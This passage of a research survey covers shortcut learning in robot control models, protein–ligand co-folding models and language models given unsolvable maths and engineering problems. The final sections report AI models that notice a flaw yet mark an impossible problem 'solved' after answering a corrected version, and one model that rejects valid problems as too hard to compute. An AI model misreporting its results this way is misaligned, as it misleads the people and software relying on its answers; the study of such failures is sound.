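In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) broke a different invariant, that the robot can carry out every instruction it receives. They wrote 1,413 instructions that contradicted themselves, named absent objects, gave the wrong location for an object or asked for something physically impossible. They compared each trial with one that began from the same starting state but used a valid instruction for the same task.

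The eight models completed between 78.7% and 99.0% of the valid tasks. Given the faulty instructions, they still completed the original task in 22.5% (OpenVLA) to 77.2% (π0.5) of trials. This is sometimes reasonable, such as when someone asks for the bowl to the left of the plate and the only bowl is on the right. But it makes little sense when the instruction asks for something impossible.

A robot that fails under a faulty instruction may still be attempting the original task rather than refusing. Hou and colleagues looked at trials in which a model failed under the faulty instruction but succeeded at the matched valid task. On average, each model's arm still moved 59% to 74% as far toward the original target as it had in the valid trial, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence".

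Telling the models to check the instruction first did not reliably help. For π0-FAST, it cut completion of the original task under faulty instructions by 20.8 percentage points, but it also cut success on valid tasks by 38.8 points. Counting only the faulty instructions that the robot failed to carry out would have made this look like an improvement.

### Separating the scene shortcut from the instruction shortcut

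A model that moves the arm to the wrong place may be ignoring the instruction, or it may be using the instruction to recall where the named object used to be. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed two tests to distinguish these explanations. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm was heading even if the grasp failed.

The main tests used five tasks from LIBERO-Object. In this suite, the object to pick up is always at one of two fixed places. An object's place in the demonstrations where it is the target is its *training place*. A model with the *scene shortcut* goes to the usual target place for the scene, while a model with the *instruction shortcut* goes to the training place of the object the instruction names.

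In the first test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction. Both shortcuts then lead to the same wrong place, because the named object is also the scene's usual target. The test shows whether a model finds the moved object, but not which shortcut a failing model used.

In the other test, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene and asked for a different object. Suppose that in training the soup was always at A and the juice was always at B. In the soup's scene, the soup is at A, something else is at B, and the juice is at C. If the instruction asks for the juice, the scene shortcut leads the robot to A, the instruction shortcut leads it to B, and the intended solution leads it to C. The researchers chose five requests for which these three places differed.

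| Model | Trials per test | Object moved: closed at its training place | Object moved: closed on the object | New request: closed at the scene's usual place | New request: closed at the named object's training place | New request: closed on the named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
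| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Five of the models have almost identical results when only the object moves, but their results differ when the request is new. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly read the task from the scene, while the three π models respond to the instruction but usually go to a remembered place instead of the object.

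This helps explain why π0 did so badly without instructions even in scenes with only one task. It may also explain part of Xie and Alanwar's result for π0.5. When they swapped instructions on LIBERO-Object, the model completed the requested task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. If the arm went to where the named object had been in training, it would often reach a third object and complete neither task.

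Jiang and colleagues' simulated tests are harder to reconcile with this. They also used LIBERO-Object, but π0.5 went for the scene's original object in 86.5% of trials. In some of those trials, the newly requested object may have occupied the same place in training as the original one, so both shortcuts led to the original object. Differences in the teams' fine-tuning could also matter.

As in the earlier examples, the instruction shortcut equals the intended rule plus a term that is zero in every demonstration. Here, that term is the difference between the named object's position in training and its current position.

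### Cutting the pathways from instruction to action

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether π0.5 had failed to find the moved object or had found it but not gone to it. They measured how strongly the words for an object attended to different parts of the image. After the object moved, π0.5's attention shifted to the new location, where it was 6.4 times the image average. π0's attention there was below average. This suggested that π0.5 could locate the object, but attention alone doesn't show that the model used the information.

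The instruction can reach π0.5's action generator in two ways. In the *grounding pathway*, the model first combines the instruction with the image, and the action generator reads the result. In the *direct pathway*, the action generator reads the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway separately by masking its attention connections.

In two of the five tasks, the object was moved to the other position used in training, where a model might go without seeing it. This experiment therefore used a stricter count that excluded the times the gripper closed on the object in those two tasks, which reduced the baseline to 29 of 200.

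| Pathway blocked | Object moved: closed on the object | Object moved: closed at its training place | Familiar scene: closed on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 | 119 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Grounding | 0 of 200 | 112 of 200 | 213 of 250 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 | 61 of 200 | 199 of 200 |
| Both | 4 of 200 | 86 of 200 | not tested |

The grounding pathway was therefore guiding the arm towards the moved object, while the direct pathway often pulled it back to where the object had been in training. In familiar scenes these are the same place, so either pathway alone was usually enough. When the direct pathway was blocked in those scenes, the arm missed only one more reach in 200, so a developer who tested only familiar scenes would conclude that the direct pathway hardly mattered. Training did not expose the problem either, because the demonstrations never penalised the model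 for recalling a place instead of looking for the object.

Another test supports this account of the direct pathway. In a task about orange juice, Zhang and colleagues sent the instruction for a different object through the direct pathway and left the grounding pathway unchanged. In 16 of 50 trials, the gripper closed where that object had been during training. It never closed there when the direct pathway carried the original instruction or nothing.

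With the direct pathway blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in only about a third of trials, so removing the shortcut was not enough. Blocking the direct pathway in π0 did not help, and the gripper still closed at the training location in 198 of 200 trials. Similar mistakes can therefore have different causes, and a fix for one model may not work for another.

### Changing how the model trains

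Lian and colleagues changed the training objective to favour actions that reveal the instruction. Their model learns to predict actions from the scene alone as well as from the scene and instruction together. Training then adds a reward based on

log p(l | a, v) − log p(l | v),

which is high when the action makes the instruction much easier to guess than the scene alone does.

If the scene determines the instruction exactly, p(l | v) is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The other logarithm can't be above zero, so with perfect estimates this quantity can't be positive. The objective can help when scenes leave doubt about the task or when the model can't yet infer the task perfectly from the scene, but it can't make up for the lack of evidence about what to do when the same scene comes with a different instruction.

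The method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulated test for models trained on recordings of real robots, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. In a real task with four vegetables, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8%. But the demonstrations for all four vegetables came from the same scene, so the model already needed the instruction to determine which vegetable was the target. The results show that the method can improve performance, but they don't show that it can overcome an exact invariant.

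Another approach removes the images from part of training. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) first trained a model on short movements with opposite instructions, such as "move upward" and "move downward". The model moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases when the image matched the instruction, but in only 35% when the image came from the opposite movement, which is worse than guessing.

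The team then cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short segments, described each one in words and trained a model to predict the movements without images. Combining this with ordinary pretraining raised success on real robots by 45 percentage points compared with no pretraining. Some of that gain could come from pretraining of any kind. Image-free training alone did better than ordinary pretraining alone, which is stronger evidence for the method. But image-free training can't teach a robot to find an object, so the model still needs training with images.

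### Correcting the model while it acts

*Guidance* changes a trained model's predictions without changing its weights. Fang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), predicts one action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference. With CAG, π0.5 touched the requested object in 40.5% of trials on their swapped instructions, up from 30.8%, and completed the task in 16.8%, up from 13.2%.

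If the instruction itself triggers a shortcut, CAG can strengthen that too. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated the two pathways separately. π0.5 generates movements by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. At each step, their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), compares the usual prediction v with predictions made while each pathway is blocked. These comparisons give the grounding pathway's contribution, g, and the direct pathway's contribution, d. The corrected prediction is

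v + 5g − d.

This removes the direct contribution and amplifies the grounding one. It doesn't require retraining the model or giving it the object's location.

The table compares both methods with RSS, which needs extra training. The moved-object columns cover LIBERO-Object, the changed-request column averages three suites, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Reached moved object | Completed task with moved object | Reached target after changed request | Completed familiar tasks |
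|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 unchanged | 22.0 | 16.6 | 44.6 | 96.7 |
| π0.5 with CAG | 26.6 | 16.4 | 47.7 | 87.7 |
| π0.5 with PSG | 52.6 | 40.8 | 50.4 | 95.2 |
| RSS | 78.8 | 54.8 | 58.8 | 96.6 |

CAG made one failure much worse. When the alphabet soup had been moved, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 trials without guidance but in only 5 with CAG. Most of the other attempts went to the butter, which was where the soup had been during training.

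Zhang and colleagues chose PSG's settings using some of the test tasks, but the gain was similar on trials that shared no task or starting state with those. On these trials, reaching rose from 18.2% to 42.5%. The benefit depended on whether the model could locate the object. Reaches for milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50, but reaches for barbecue sauce did not rise, because its name did not draw the model's attention to the right object. PSG also barely helped π0, which reached 1.2% of moved objects with it. PSG helped much less with changed requests than with moved objects.

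### Demonstrating several tasks in one scene

Collecting data for several tasks in each scene breaks the invariant. If k equally common tasks share a scene, a model that ignores the instruction can succeed at most 1/k of the time. This worked in LIBERO-Goal, where models trained on the ten tasks followed nearly all swapped instructions for those tasks.

Adding such data to existing demonstrations has been less successful. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) created 59 new tasks in existing LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original tasks but only 21.4% of the new ones. When the request changed only where to put the object, the model failed in all 260 trials.

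Hou and Zhao then fine-tuned π0.5 on different combinations of new and original tasks:

| Training tasks | New tasks tested | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 1 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | 5 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | 5 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | 16 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | 16 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

A model trained on one task can memorise it, so the 90% result is not evidence that the model follows instructions. The 28% result is more relevant but still low. Adding the other original tasks reduced it to 4%, perhaps because most of the data again came from scenes with one task, where the shortcut worked.

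Hou and Zhao interpret the decline with more tasks as a fundamental limit of current models. I doubt that, because ordinary training succeeds on LIBERO-Goal.

The experiments fine-tuned a model that had already learned the original tasks, using a small set-up on a single graphics card, so the limit may be partly due to the training.

Two new data sets were designed with two instructions for each starting scene. For *HapTile* (2026), a collection of demonstrations that includes touch data, operators recorded two outcomes for each task from identical starting conditions, with a different instruction for each. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes a much larger simulated set with 203,148 demonstrations. Every scene has two minimally different instructions, but only one of them comes with demonstrations, so the training data keeps the invariant and every scene provides a matched pair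 for testing.

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefit of several tasks per scene without recording more demonstrations. During fine-tuning, they keep an image and change its instruction to a new combination of familiar skills, such as picking up the yellow cube and placing it on the green plate. No demonstration shows the correct movements for that image and instruction, so the method finds a recording of the skill the instruction calls for and trains the model's representation of the instruction to predict the movements in that recording. This improved success on new combinations for three models in simulation and for π0.5 on a real robot. The method still requires a demonstration of every individual skill.

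## Protein models trained only on molecules that bind

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a *ligand*. A *co-folding model* takes a protein's sequence of residues and a ligand's chemical structure and predicts where their atoms will be when the two are together. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3.

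These models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. An entry includes a ligand only if the ligand bound to the protein, because a molecule that doesn't bind leaves no joint structure to solve. The training data therefore have the invariant that every ligand comes with a protein that has a suitable place for it.

The invariant in this case comes from selection, whereas CoinRun's came from a line of code and the robots' came from how operators set up scenes. The archive includes only experimental results in which the molecule binds. Laboratories also learn which molecules fail to bind, but *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that pharmaceutical companies keep many of these results private.

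Selection also produces a near-invariant. Ligands for a given protein family usually sit in the same pocket, the *orthosteric* site, where the protein's natural partner binds. The archive has fewer *allosteric* ligands, which bind elsewhere on the protein. According to *Seq2Pocket*, some data sets exaggerate the pattern by keeping only a protein's main binding site, even when experiments have found others.

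A model can therefore place a ligand by recognising the protein and using the binding position it learned for that family. The intended method is to find the position that the forces between the atoms favour. Both methods give much the same answer as long as the usual pocket suits the ligand.

### Three ways to spoil a pocket

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) distinguished the two methods by altering only the protein's pocket. It tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

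The main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged residues in CDK2's binding pocket hold ATP's negatively charged phosphate tail in place. The models had trained on this complex, and with the pocket unaltered, their errors ranged from 0.2 Å for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold All-Atom. An ångström (Å) is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a prediction with an error below 2 Å usually counts as correct.

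Masters and colleagues then replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways:

- *Glycine* has almost no side chain, so it removes the charges that hold the phosphates and leaves an empty space.
- *Phenylalanine* has a bulky, water-repelling ring, so 11 of them should fill the pocket and push ATP out.
- *Dissimilar residues* differ strongly from the originals in polarity p and volume v. The measure is √[(Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²], where each σ is a standard deviation. In CDK2, six residues became tryptophan, the largest amino acid. Three became aspartate, whose negative charge repels the phosphates, and the two positively charged lysines became glycine.

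To check these expectations, the team ran simulations that calculate the forces between atoms and estimate how often ATP would stay in the pocket.

| Pocket | Simulated probability that ATP stays bound | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 | ATP in the pocket |
| All glycine | 0.42 | Same overall pose, with small shifts in some models |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | ATP entirely in the pocket (RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1) or still drawn towards it |
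| Dissimilar residues | 0.00 | ATP in the original site, with little change of pose |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than the other two. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its way in, so a model that leaves it in the original site may be partly right. The other two alterations rule out binding in the simulations, yet the models still favoured the original site. In several predictions, atoms of the protein and the ligand overlapped. The models did respond a little to the dissimilar residues. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked part of ATP against one of the new tryptophans, which is a favourable contact.

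The second example was MEK1 with an inhibitor that occupies its ATP site, a complex that none of the four models had trained on. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 placed the inhibitor correctly, then kept nearly the same pose through all three alterations. RoseTTAFold All-Atom missed the pose even in the unaltered protein. So the behaviour isn't limited to memorised complexes. But the pocket was hardly new, because MEK1 belongs to the same large family as CDK2. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, also notes that the training data of a later model, Boltz-2, include MEK1 structures with ATP-like molecules bound.

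Masters and colleagues also altered the pockets of 285 complexes from a standard benchmark and tested only AlphaFold 3 on them. Among high-confidence predictions, 78% had the correct pose with the original pocket, and between 42% and 52% had it after the alterations. The alterations therefore eliminated roughly a third to nearly half of the correct poses, so AlphaFold 3 does not ignore the pocket completely. The team did not simulate these complexes, and some of the glycine pockets could probably still hold their ligands. All the original structures date from before AlphaFold 3's training cutoff, according to *Robustness of Protein–Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Models to Docked and Predicted Structures*.

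### Changing the ligand instead

Another pair of tests changed the molecule instead of the pocket. The enzyme glucose dehydrogenase holds glucose mainly through hydrogen bonds. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, and each methyl group removes a hydrogen bond and adds bulk. In simulations, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 with one methyl group, 0.06 with two and zero with three.

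As the sugar gained methyl groups, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually placed it outside the pocket but still nearby, while Boltz-1 placed even the fully methylated sugar close to the original site. Chai-1 placed it away from the pocket after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count Chai-1's result as the expected response, but their simulations suggest that a sugar with one methyl group would usually stay in the pocket.

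In the other test, they replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positive pocket should repel. In simulations, none of these molecules kept ATP's original pose. The first positive group barely changed any model's prediction. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it. Chai-1 was the quickest to respond to methyl groups but among the slowest to respond to charge, which would be odd if it had learned general rules about the forces involved.

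### Why the ligand stays put

These experiments measured how little the predictions depend on the pocket, but they didn't test the cause. To test whether the make-up of the archive is responsible, someone would have to train the same model on archives that differ only in whether they contain pairs that don't bind.

Masters and colleagues suggest a more immediate cause, which is that much of the model's input stays the same when the protein is altered. Most co-folding models also receive an *alignment*, a set of related sequences from a database search, and sometimes the known structures of related proteins. Changing 11 residues barely affects which relatives the search returns. The team found no link between a protein's number of training examples and the model's sensitivity to the alterations. This counts against the idea that models just memorise the most common proteins. But it is little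 evidence for or against the influence of an invariant that holds throughout the archive, because such an invariant would affect rare and common proteins alike.

*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) reports a similar insensitivity in predictions of the protein's own shape. The team replaced 5% to 70% of the residues in each of 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should disrupt the structure. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. It also kept the fold of most of these proteins when the team deleted 10% of their residues. With 20% replaced, AlphaFold 3's average confidence was 0.62, above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high.

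ESMFold, which reads a single sequence without an alignment, changed its predictions much sooner, mostly between 20% and 40% replacement. That fits the explanation based on alignments. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the cause could also be the architecture, a tendency to respond only once the changes are large enough, or training data made up almost entirely of stable natural proteins. The stability of those proteins is another invariant that comes from selection, since a protein that doesn't fold rarely yields a structure. But ESMFold learned from natural proteins too, so the data alone can't explain why the two models differ.

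Nobody made the mutated proteins in a laboratory, so the study can't show that either model's answers were right. The team also tested 15 proteins known to switch between folds, mutating the regions responsible for the switch. AlphaFold 3 generally kept its original prediction for these too.

### Ligands that bind outside the usual pocket

Allosteric ligands break the near-invariant without unnatural mutations, so testing models on them avoids the question of how much a failure on an artificial protein proves. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* (Obendorf, Doering and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on zovegalisib, a drug that binds to a hidden allosteric pocket of the protein PI3Kα. Every model put the drug in the ATP site, about 16 Å from its true position. This did not change when the team blocked the ATP site or told Boltz-2 which residues the drug should touch.

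That example involves a single drug, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes of GPCRs, a large class of cell-membrane receptors that many drugs target. The complexes came from receptor families with no structures in the training data. The model predicted the core of the receptors well, but its top-ranked ligand pose was within 2.5 Å of the true one in only 37% of cases. It often placed allosteric ligands in the orthosteric pocket. Zhang and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in the training data caused this, but they did not test that directly.

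A comparison with Boltz-2 somewhat supports the idea that the models rely on memory. Boltz-2 had trained on 73 of the 253 complexes, and most of its improvement was on those. On the other 180, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

Boltz-2 did take account of an occupied site in Hasyim's tests on the protein p38α. With one ligand, the model placed it in the ATP site with a probability of 99.97%. When Hasyim added a second ligand that also binds there, the model moved the first to another pocket, where it binds in experiments, with a probability of 99.99%. However, both arrangements match structures in the model's training data. Blocking the usual site did not help with zovegalisib, perhaps because the models had no comparable example of the alternative.

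The failures may also occur because physical and evolutionary differences make allosteric sites intrinsically harder to predict. *Explainable AI reveals the allosteric blind spot in protein-ligand binding predictions* raises this possibility alongside memorised binding sites, based on a test on 17 proteins in which several models placed orthosteric ligands well and allosteric ones badly. Better results from a model trained on more allosteric examples would favour memorisation as the explanation. *Seq2Pocket* describes a similar test with a simpler model that only predicts where binding sites are. Training on all experimentally identified sites, instead of just the main ones, improved every measure of accuracy, including a standard one by more than 5%.

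### New ligands for a familiar pocket

Co-folding models can do very well on tests that keep the invariants of their training data. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested them on unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Of the 489 structures that were clear enough to judge, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each predicted about 70% to within 2 Å, and Boltz-2 predicted 53%. Docking, an older method that fits a ligand into a fixed protein structure using approximate physical energies, got 40% right.

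This result is useful to drug designers, who often have to work out how each new variant of a known ligand sits in the same pocket. But every molecule in the test bound to Mac1's active site, and up to 326 earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cutoffs. The shortcut would therefore have been enough to find the site, though not to predict every detail of the pose.

The models often placed a ligand correctly without predicting how the protein would change shape around it. AlphaFold 3 predicted only 4 of the 19 backbone flips and none of the 20 loop openings. Obendorf and colleagues found the same mismatch in other proteins.

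Kim and colleagues saw no meaningful link between accuracy and how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data, but Škrinjar and colleagues found a clear one across 2,600 complexes newer than the training cutoff. For familiar cases, copying the ligand's position from the most similar training structure was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Docking that started from the correct protein structure did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the unfamiliar ones were not physically harder.

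The teams measured similarity differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures. Škrinjar and colleagues also compared how the ligands sat in their pockets, and showed that chemically different ligands can adopt almost the same pose. A ligand with a new chemical structure may therefore still bind in a pose similar to one in the training data.

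Physics-based software can correct some wrong poses. Zhang and colleagues used it to refine 84 GPCR predictions in which the ligand was near the right site but in the wrong pose, and in 45 cases a correct pose was among the top five candidates. Some of the team work for Schrödinger, which makes the software. The model's confidence also helped to identify bad predictions. It was always below 0.80 when the model had put an allosteric ligand in the orthosteric pocket, whereas more than 75% of the poses with confidence above 0.95 were correct.

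### Training on molecules that do not bind

It isn't obvious how to add non-binding pairs to a co-folding model's training data. The model learns by comparing its predicted positions with the true ones, and a pair that doesn't bind has no true joint position. One option is to give the model a separate output that predicts whether a pair binds. Boltz-2 has such an output, in a module that also predicts how strongly a ligand binds.

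Kim and colleagues checked whether different scores could separate binders from non-binders among molecules that laboratories had tested on three other proteins. The table shows how well each score ranked binders above non-binders. Random guessing would give 0.50.

| Protein | Molecules tested | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted strength | Docking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
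| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 0.46 | about 0.71 | about 0.71 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score was of little use here, though it had predicted fairly well which Mac1 poses were correct. This makes sense because the score estimates the accuracy of a pose, and the model was trained on pairs that bind. Docking had an advantage because the molecules came from lists produced by docking.

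Boltz-2's binding module can also respond to changes in the pocket. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* (Suenaga and Okimoto, 2026) compared the module's predictions with laboratory measurements for mutations that make cancers resistant to drugs. The predicted and measured changes in drug strength correlated at 0.72. One mutation made dasatinib about 2,000 times weaker, and Boltz-2 predicted a 63-fold loss. The same mutation made ponatinib five times weaker, and Boltz-2 predicted a threefold loss. These are well-studied drugs and mutations, so Boltz-2 may have learned from similar measurements. Even so, the result shows that when one output is insensitive to the pocket, others may still respond to it.

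However, the module's two outputs don't always agree. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* reports that Boltz-2 predicted at least weak binding for almost every compound in the paper's tests, including many to which it gave a very low probability of binding.

The choice of non-binding examples in training also matters. *BindCLIP* (2026) describes a model that ranks molecules by how likely they are to bind to a given pocket, but does not output a joint structure. Adding randomly chosen molecules as non-binders improved its rankings only slightly, because most were too easy to tell from real binders. It did best when its training included non-binders that were hard to tell from binders.

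## Language models trained on problems that always have an answer

Language models learn mathematics mostly from problems that have an answer, much as co-folding models train only on molecules that bind. Exam boards, competition setters and textbook authors make sure that each problem has an answer. For reinforcement learning, developers also leave out problems that have no answer to store, because a program typically rewards the model when its final answer matches a stored one.

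The invariant is that every training problem contains enough information to determine an answer. The intended solution is to check whether a problem does and, if so, give the answer. The shortcut is to give the most plausible answer without checking. Both produce the same answers on the training problems.

The reward can even favour the shortcut, because no model checks perfectly whether a problem has an answer. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, 1 for replying "I don't know" when there is no answer, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that a problem has no answer, given its text, and let q be the probability that the model's answer is right if there is one. On average, answering earns (1 − p)q and replying "I don't know" earns p.

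When every training problem has an answer, p is zero and refusing earns no reward. A model that refuses a hard problem because it mistakes it for an impossible one loses reward it might have earned by guessing. Training therefore discourages refusing. In the bracket task, by contrast, the two rules did equally well on the training data.

SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, originally contained only questions that the passages answered. The first large repair of this kind came in 2018, when SQuAD 2.0 added unanswerable ones. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, credits SQuAD 2.0 with establishing the usual test, in which the source lacks a fact needed to answer the question and the model should decline to answer.

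### How to make a problem unanswerable

The simplest method is to delete something the solver needs. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems in this and other ways. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. The answer is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", four different boards fit:

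| Numbers on the board | Erased number |
|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 37 |

A model trained only on answerable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model also trained on unanswerable problems correctly replied that it didn't know. But it explained that infinitely many combinations would fit, when there are only four, and counting refusals would not catch this mistake.

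The other alterations made a condition vague, added an unrealistic one, referred to something not in the problem, or removed the question. Two team members checked samples by hand and found that about 87% of o3-mini's alterations had worked, so some of the problems labelled unanswerable probably have an answer.

Some puzzles are impossible even though no information is missing. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, which can't be done with 1, 1, 2 and 3. A third way to make a problem unsolvable is to add a contradiction. This takes more care in a realistic problem, because someone has to establish that the contradiction rules out every solution.

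### Thirty impossible engineering problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, built 30 matched pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and a flawed one that differed in a single value or assumption. There were six pairs for each of five flaws:

- a load greater than the one at which a beam collapses
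- a gauge reading that contradicts the way a beam lifts off its support
- a curved strip that is supposed to snap through but is too shallow to do so
- a turbine disk spinning faster than the speed at which it bursts
- a ring that is supposedly still tight on its shaft after a test that loosened it

Two independent programs solved every problem, and their answers had to agree to one part in a million. A third program confirmed the flaws in the first three groups.

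Yang and Wang tested 14 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models worked without tools and had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". The ordinary prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed. A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it left out a required answer.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only two. The models' ability to solve valid problems did not fully explain these differences. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed problems and Opus 4.8 rejected only 7. The matched pairs allow a closer comparison, shown here for four Anthropic models.

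| Model | Valid versions solved | Flawed versions rejected | Flawed versions rejected where the model had solved the valid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 22 of 29 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 5 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 26 of 28 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 16 |

Opus 4.8 could therefore solve most of the valid problems and still accept the impossible versions of them. Yang and Wang chose the problem types partly because they were hard for Sonnet 5, so its figures are probably worse than they would be on a neutral selection.

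The valid versions also showed that the open model gpt-oss-120b had rejected 10 flawed problems without recognizing their flaws. It rejected 14 valid problems too, and in every rejection its only stated reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models identified the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

Models failed on one of the gauge problems in several ways. A beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge at that end shows it moved down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then ignored the reading, solved the problem for a lifted end and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on it.

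Fable 5.1's reply was typical of how the newer models failed. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it answered a corrected version and reported the original problem as solved. Eight of the 12 involved the gauge, where ignoring a bad reading is a natural repair. An engineer who read the whole reply might well find it helpful. But five of the 11 replies mentioned the correction only in the text, so software that read only the structured answer would receive numbers marked "solved".

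Older and smaller models failed in other ways. In 14 of the 30 flawed problems, Sonnet 5 did the calculation that reveals the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it in 21 of the 30. Other AI models classified these replies. Two of them, working independently, agreed closely, but no human expert checked their labels.

### The effect of a warning

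For the first nine pairs, Yang and Wang also tried a prompt that told the model to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data and replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed". Rejections rose from 3 to 9 for Opus 5, from 1 to 9 for Opus 4.8 and from 0 to 8 for Sonnet 5. However, five models rejected more of the valid problems, up to three of the nine. GPT-5.5 handled both versions correctly in seven pairs without this prompt but in only four with it.

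The warning had both added an instruction to check and changed the reporting format. In a later test, Yang and Wang changed only the format, which now offered "flawed" as an option and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They reran the original format over the same period for comparison. Sonnet 5 reached its usage limit, so its row covers 16 pairs instead of 30.

| Model | Flawed rejected: "cannot solve" offered | Flawed rejected: "flawed" offered | Valid solved: "cannot solve" offered | Valid solved: "flawed" offered | Both versions right, before and after |
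|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 12, 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 30 | 24 | 19 | 8, 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 30 | 29 | 25 | 26, 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0, 7 |

A few words in the reporting format therefore made more difference than using a newer model instead of an older one. Besides supplying a label, the format may also have prompted the models to look for a defect, since a request for the type of defect suggests that there may be one. This is more likely given that Opus 4.8 had not stated the flaw in most of the problems it missed earlier.

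The table also shows how much the count can vary between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed problems in three runs, then only 12 with the same prompt about a day later. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether the model's answers vary more than the first three runs showed.

### Do models detect the flaw and answer anyway?

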